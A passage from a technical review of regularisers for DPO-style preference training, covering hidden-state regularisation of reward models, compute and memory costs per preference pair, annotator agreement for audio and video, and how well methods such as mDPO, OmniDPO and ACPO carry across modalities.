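If the encoder is frozen, $s_w$ and $s_l$ don't depend on the policy, so without a kernel the similarity term is a constant and has no effect on training. With a curved kernel, the term can change how strongly each pair affects the policy. It then acts as a weight on the pair, much as in Sem-DPO, rather than a penalty on the policy's representations.

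The RBF kernel also has a problem as printed, because $\kappa(z) = \exp(-z^2/2\sigma^2)$ is highest when $z$ is zero. With $\gamma = 0$ and $\sigma = 1$, the objective is 1 for a policy that assigns both answers equal probability and 0.14 for one that makes the chosen answer 7.4 times as likely. Maximising it would train the model not to favour the chosen answer. Das and colleagues report that RBF was their best single kernel, so their experiments presumably used a different form.

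Das and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.3 with 12 text data sets and report better results than DPO on safety, reasoning and three other kinds of task. The mixture of kernels takes three to four times as much computation as DPO. To use the method on images, a developer would have to replace the text encoder with one that can compare a prompt with an image, and Das and colleagues list the computation these comparisons require as a limitation. The answer to question (c) is yes, and each version of the method works only with the kinds of data its encoder can process.

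### Protecting the hidden states of a reward model

Developers usually build a reward model for RLHF by replacing a language model's output layer, or *head*, with a new one that produces a score. The new head starts with random weights, so the first updates can damage the features that the language model had already learned to represent in its hidden states.

Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, keep the original head next to the new one. Both heads read the same hidden states, and the loss is

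$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{reward}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{text}}$$

The first term trains the new head to score the chosen answer above the rejected one. The second trains the original head on the same pairs, so the hidden states must remain useful for writing text. Yang and colleagues tried three versions of the second term: DPO with a reference model, DPO without one, and a supervised loss on the chosen answer. The supervised loss was the most reliable, and it needs no reference model. They motivate it with the same kind of argument used for the supervised term in RPO.

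The table shows how often reward models based on Gemma-2B picked the preferred answer. The first column uses held-out data from the training collection, and the other two use different collections.

| | Unified-Feedback | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 400,000 pairs | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| With supervised term, 400,000 pairs | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| Standard, 40,000 pairs | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
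| Three reward models combined, 40,000 pairs | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
| With supervised term, 40,000 pairs | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

The term helped most on HHH-Alignment, where a regularised model trained on 40,000 pairs did better than a standard one trained on ten times as many. Freezing the hidden states was worse than standard training, scoring 68.6% on HHH-Alignment with 40,000 pairs. The hidden states therefore need to change somewhat, and guiding that change with the text loss seems to work better than preventing it.

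Yang and colleagues also tested over-optimisation, using a fixed "gold" reward model to score the results. A policy generated up to 405 answers to each prompt, and the trained reward model selected the best. With 7-billion-parameter reward models, the selected answers reached an average gold score of about 1.5 with the added term and about 0.5 without it. The regularised model was also more robust when they reversed 25% of the labels.

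This regulariser needs no dictionary, encoder or extra data, but it needs a reward model that can also generate. The loss would apply unchanged to a vision-language model, which has a text head that can be kept, although the published tests cover only text. An image scorer built on CLIP has no text head, so a developer would have to find another task that keeps its features intact, such as matching pictures with their captions, and collect captioned pictures for training.

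## What the dependencies cost, and where generality has been tested

A regulariser can require extra computing time, memory, labels or design work. The computing time depends mostly on how many log-probabilities the loss formula contains, because each one requires a *pass*, in which a model processes an input and an output to compute how probable the output is.

### Passes per preference pair

DPO scores two outputs with two models, the policy and a reference, so it takes four forward passes per pair. Training also needs a backward pass through the policy for each output, to compute how each parameter should change. A common rule of thumb is that a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass. If a forward pass takes 1 unit, the policy uses 3 units per output and the reference uses 1, for a total of 8 units per pair.

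The training times in the GANPO experiments roughly fit this rule. SimPO uses no reference model, so it should need 6 units, and DPO should take a third longer. When Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on four A100 GPUs, SimPO took 3 hours 11 minutes and DPO took 4 hours 20 minutes, or 36% longer.

The next table applies the same rule to other losses. The last column is for developers who have stored the reference model's results, so it leaves out that model's passes.

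| | Policy passes, trained | Policy passes, forward only | Reference passes | Cost | Cost with stored results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| ACPO | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| GANPO | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8, plus discriminators | – |
| mDPO | 3 | 0 | 3 | 12 | 9 |
| OmniDPO | 4 | 0 | 4 | 16 | 12 |
| MoD-DPO | 2 | 4 | 2 | 12 | 10 |

ACPO calculates its coefficient from rewards that DPO already computes. In mDPO, both models must also score the chosen answer with the altered image, while the anchor reuses an existing reward. OmniDPO does the same for two altered inputs, so it takes twice as much compute as DPO. *MCM-DPO* (2025), on written descriptions of web images, also has separate terms for the image and the surrounding text. MoD-DPO scores both answers under each corrupted input but treats the results as fixed, so these extra forward passes need no backward pass.

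Because the reference model is frozen, a developer can compute its probabilities once and store them. Wang and colleagues trained mDPO for three epochs, so storing the probabilities would have cut the reference model's forward passes from nine per pair to three. ACPO and GANPO were trained for only one epoch, so storage would save no computation, but it would keep the reference model out of memory during training.

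The reference model's outputs can be stored for mDPO only if each altered image stays the same, so drawing a new random crop every time would rule this out. Cosgrove and colleagues generated a separate training set for each way of altering the sound, which makes storage possible. Diffusion-DPO draws new noise at every step, so its reference errors keep changing and can't be reused. MoD-DPO's forward-only passes use the current policy, so their results go out of date as soon as the policy changes.

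GANPO could in principle store the reference model's hidden states, but they take up far more space than the log-probabilities DPO stores. For 10,000 pairs, DPO stores 20,000 numbers, or about 80 kilobytes. GANPO would need about 33 gigabytes if each answer has 200 tokens and each hidden state has 4,096 numbers.

### Models in memory

Keeping a second copy of an 8-billion-parameter model as the reference takes about 16 gigabytes of memory at the usual 16-bit precision. Developers can avoid this by training only an adapter, as Wang et al. and Cosgrove et al. did, because switching the adapter off turns the policy back into the reference model.

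An external model needs to stay in memory only if its inputs change during training. Sem-DPO's encoder and DA-DPO's two scorers process only the fixed preference pairs, so a developer can run them before training and then unload them. GARDO's scorers must stay loaded because they score each new image as the policy generates it.

GANPO also needs its discriminators throughout training, because they read the policy's changing hidden states. In the published design for Llama, each of the two discriminators has about 16 million parameters, so together they add only 0.4% to the model's size. Tuning is the harder part because the policy and the discriminators train against each other, and Jiang and colleagues list it as a limitation.

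### Labels outside text

Extra labels are probably less reliable for audio and video than for text. In *Align Anything*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) collected preferences across text, images, audio and video. To measure how consistently people chose between two outputs, they had 10 annotators compare 100 pairs from each task. They also tried adding *language feedback*, a written critique of each output with suggestions for improving it.

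| Task | Agreement | With language feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Text answers to text | 73.2% | 74.1% |
| Text answers about images | 62.5% | 70.5% |
| Text answers about video | 62.1% | 67.2% |
| Text answers about audio | 61.8% | 68.6% |
| Generated images | 63.2% | 69.2% |
| Generated video | 60.8% | 65.8% |
| Generated audio | 58.7% | 64.3% |

The paper's caption describes agreement between people, but the text discusses agreement between people and AI judges, so it is unclear who agreed with whom. The reported uncertainty is also as high as 7 points for some tasks.

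These figures allow a rough estimate of how much more data sound or video would need. Suppose that two judges err independently at the same rate $\varepsilon$. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement $a$ satisfies

$$a = (1-\varepsilon)^2 + \varepsilon^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad (1-2\varepsilon)^2 = 2a-1$$

In the theory behind rDPO, the loss that corrects for reversed labels, the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of labels that are reversed. By this estimate, questions about audio would need about 2.0 times as many pairs as text, and generated audio about 2.7 times as many. Language feedback would cut the figure for audio questions to about 1.25, but writing critiques takes longer than choosing an answer. The estimate treats every disagreement as a mistake, although people may simply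 have different preferences.

Machine-supplied labels do not remove the problem. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 3,725 pairs of outputs from nine tasks, covering text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. For each pair, the model had to pick the output that better met a written criterion, or call a tie. The best commercial model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was right 66.5% of the time. Existing models did especially badly on generated audio, generated 3D objects and edited images.

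Jin and colleagues trained their own reward model, which reached 65.4%, or 73.7% excluding ties. Its 317,000 training pairs covered text, images and generated video but no audio tasks, which shows how uneven the supply of preference data still was. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better.

Jin and colleagues also discarded more than a third of the examples when making the test set. Three annotators labelled every pair, and the team removed 23% of the examples because the criterion was invalid and then another 15% because the annotators disagreed.

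A developer with a limited budget should probably spend it on the chosen answers. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) varied the quality of the chosen and rejected answers separately, holding the other fixed. Better chosen answers consistently helped, while the quality of the rejected ones made little difference. But these experiments covered only text. In a pair about a video, the rejected answer should also be wrong in a way that only the video reveals, or the model can learn the preference without using the video.

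### Adding video to a speech model

Suppose a team has 10,000 preference pairs for a model that takes speech as input and answers in text. The team now wants the model to accept video too, and plans to collect 10,000 pairs of answers to questions about video. It can still use the old pairs, but not any reference probabilities it stored for them, because the version that accepts video is a new reference model.

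Many regularisers carry over unchanged because they use only the probabilities of the text answers. They include IPO, χPO, DPO-Positive, DPO-Shift, ACPO, label smoothing, the supervised term and mDPO's anchor. GANPO's formula also carries over, but the team would have to train new discriminators.

None of these makes the model use the video, and preference training can unexpectedly change how much it relies on each input. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) used DPO to train models to prefer factual answers over ones that followed a misleading image, then tested them on conflicting evidence from text and images. With the inputs in one order, the model relied slightly less on the image, as intended. In the other order, it already relied more on the text before DPO, and the training strengthened that bias.

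To make the model use the video, the team could add conditional terms like those in OmniDPO, which Chen and colleagues computed by masking the video or the audio. The team would need both a video term and an audio term, because the video term alone made Chen and colleagues' model worse at rejecting false claims about sound.

Finding a good way to alter the recording may take little work. Cosgrove and colleagues tried six settings for silencing parts of a recording, with validation accuracies of 68.2% to 70.4%, and four levels of noise, with accuracies of 68.3% to 69.5%. Deleting the sound altogether, which has no settings to tune, gave 71.4%. They also reused their settings on a second data set without further tuning.

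Video may still need some design of its own. *LeanPO* (2025) distinguishes video from still images by its changes over time and limits on computation. For a question about which of two events came first, a team could shuffle the frames. The shuffled clip contains the same people and objects as the original, so the model has to use the order of the frames to tell the two clips apart.

*Towards Harmless Multimodal Assistants with Blind Preference Optimization* (2025) removes the image instead of designing an alteration to it, and lets the reference model answer from the text alone. That answer becomes a second rejected answer, which DPO compares with the chosen one under the full input. The same procedure would work for video or sound, taking 12 units per pair plus the time to generate the answer. However, the blind answer may be correct if the question is easy to guess. The two answers also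 differ, so the model can again tell them apart by their wording, which mDPO's conditional term prevents.

Other methods need new labels. MoD-DPO needs a label for whether each question is about the picture or the sound. The questions in the old pairs are all about the sound, so the team could attach unrelated videos to those recordings and train the model to ignore the videos. SymMPO needs a second clip with its own preferred answer. RLHF-V needs corrected answers, and the offset loss needs a score for every answer.

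The following estimates rest on assumed working times:

| Task for 10,000 video questions | Assumed time per question | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Mark each question as visual or auditory | 5 seconds | 14 hours |
| Compare two answers, one annotator | 2 minutes | 333 hours |
| Compare two answers, three annotators | 6 minutes | 1,000 hours |
| Correct an answer | 6 minutes | 1,000 hours |

If people compared only a quarter of the pairs and a model labelled the rest, one annotator's comparison time would fall to 83 hours. DeDPO's correction for machine labels made this approach work for generated images, but it was not tested on video.

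Extra passes take little time by comparison. Jiang and colleagues' DPO run took about 17 processor-hours for UltraFeedback's roughly 61,000 text pairs. If a video pair takes five times as long as a text pair and the team goes through its data three times, DPO on the new pairs takes about 43 processor-hours, and OmniDPO takes about 85.

Repeated trials could make the design work compute-intensive. Cosgrove and colleagues reported 14 settings of the alteration, counting the combined one. Testing that many with OmniDPO would take about 1,200 processor-hours, so the team would do better to start with noise or a blank input and search further only if that fails.

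All this assumes the model still writes text. If the team wanted to generate video with a diffusion model instead, the speech pairs would be of little use, and only regularisers that work with denoising errors would still apply.

### Claims of generality and tests of it

A 2025 survey by Liu and colleagues found that DPO methods had mainly targeted text. In *Don't Let the Video Speak*, Baid (2026) similarly criticises methods for reducing hallucination because most handle only one kind of input besides text. DPO has been applied more widely, and *Multimodal Alignment and Preference Optimization for Zero-Shot Conditional RNA Generation* (2026) extends preference optimisation to RNA sequences.

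Ji and colleagues, who call DPO modality-agnostic, ran the broadest test of it in a single study. They applied the standard loss to five combinations of input and output: text answers about images; text answers about video; text answers about audio; generated images; and mixtures of images and text. Scores rose in eight of nine comparisons, but some gains were tiny. The video score went from 3.01 to 3.03 and the audio score from 6.61 to 6.64. When they used language feedback to make better pairs, these two scores reached 3.29 and 6.71.

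The study used different models for different modalities, so its results cannot be used to tell which modality DPO suits best. It also avoided the usual difficulty of getting probabilities from an image generator, because Chameleon produces pictures as tokens. Most importantly for regularisation, Ji and colleagues added nothing to DPO's own constraint.

No published study appears to have tested one added regulariser, unchanged, in two or more modalities under matched conditions. The closest evidence comes from comparing separate studies of mDPO, whose anchor had the same formula and the same threshold of zero for images and for sound. Removing the anchor eliminated about half of mDPO's gain for both images (0.46 of 0.85 points on MMHalBench) and sound (7.4 of 15.4 points). Removing the conditional term, which needs a new alteration for each modality, eliminated 71% of the gain for images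 but only 16% for sound.

This suggests that the anchor carries over better than the conditional term, but the evidence is weak. The tasks differed, $\beta$ was 0.1 for images and 0.2 for sound, and the single-letter answers in the sound experiments probably favoured the anchor.

The ACPO experiments are another indirect test of generality, because they applied several methods developed for text to models that read images. β-DPO had beaten DPO on text. On the object questions in POPE, it scored 87.23 with the 14-billion-parameter model, slightly above DPO's 86.89. With the 8-billion-parameter model, it scored 79.99, almost 7 points below DPO. Huang and colleagues used the settings from the original text experiments, so retuning β-DPO might have closed the gap without changing its formula.

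The table sets what researchers claim for the main methods, or the purpose they give, against the data they have tested them on.

| Method | Needs beyond DPO | Claim or stated purpose | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACPO | Nothing | Modality-agnostic | Questions about images |
| GANPO | Two discriminators | Inherently modality-agnostic | Text |
| mDPO | Altered inputs | Could extend to video and other inputs with several parts | Questions about images and sound |
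| OmniDPO | Altered video and sound | Models that take video, sound and text | Video with sound |
| MoD-DPO | Altered video and sound, modality of each question | Models that take video, sound and text | Video with sound |
| β-DPO, DPO-Shift | Nothing | Language models | Text, questions about images |
| χPO | Nothing | Language models | Text |
| Sem-DPO | Text encoder | Rewriting prompts for image generators | Text prompts |
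| SEE-DPO | Nothing | Diffusion models | Generated images |
| ThermoDPO | Flow model | Flow models | Generated images |
| RLHF-V | Corrected answers | Models that read images | Descriptions of images |
| MedicalDPO | Real PET scans | Estimating PET scans from CT scans | Medical images |

The two methods with the strongest claims, ACPO and GANPO, have each been tested in only one setting. A direct test of generality would be fairly simple, because models such as Qwen2.5-Omni accept text, images, sound and video. Researchers could train one such model on similar preference pairs for each kind of input, with and without the regulariser, using the same settings throughout.
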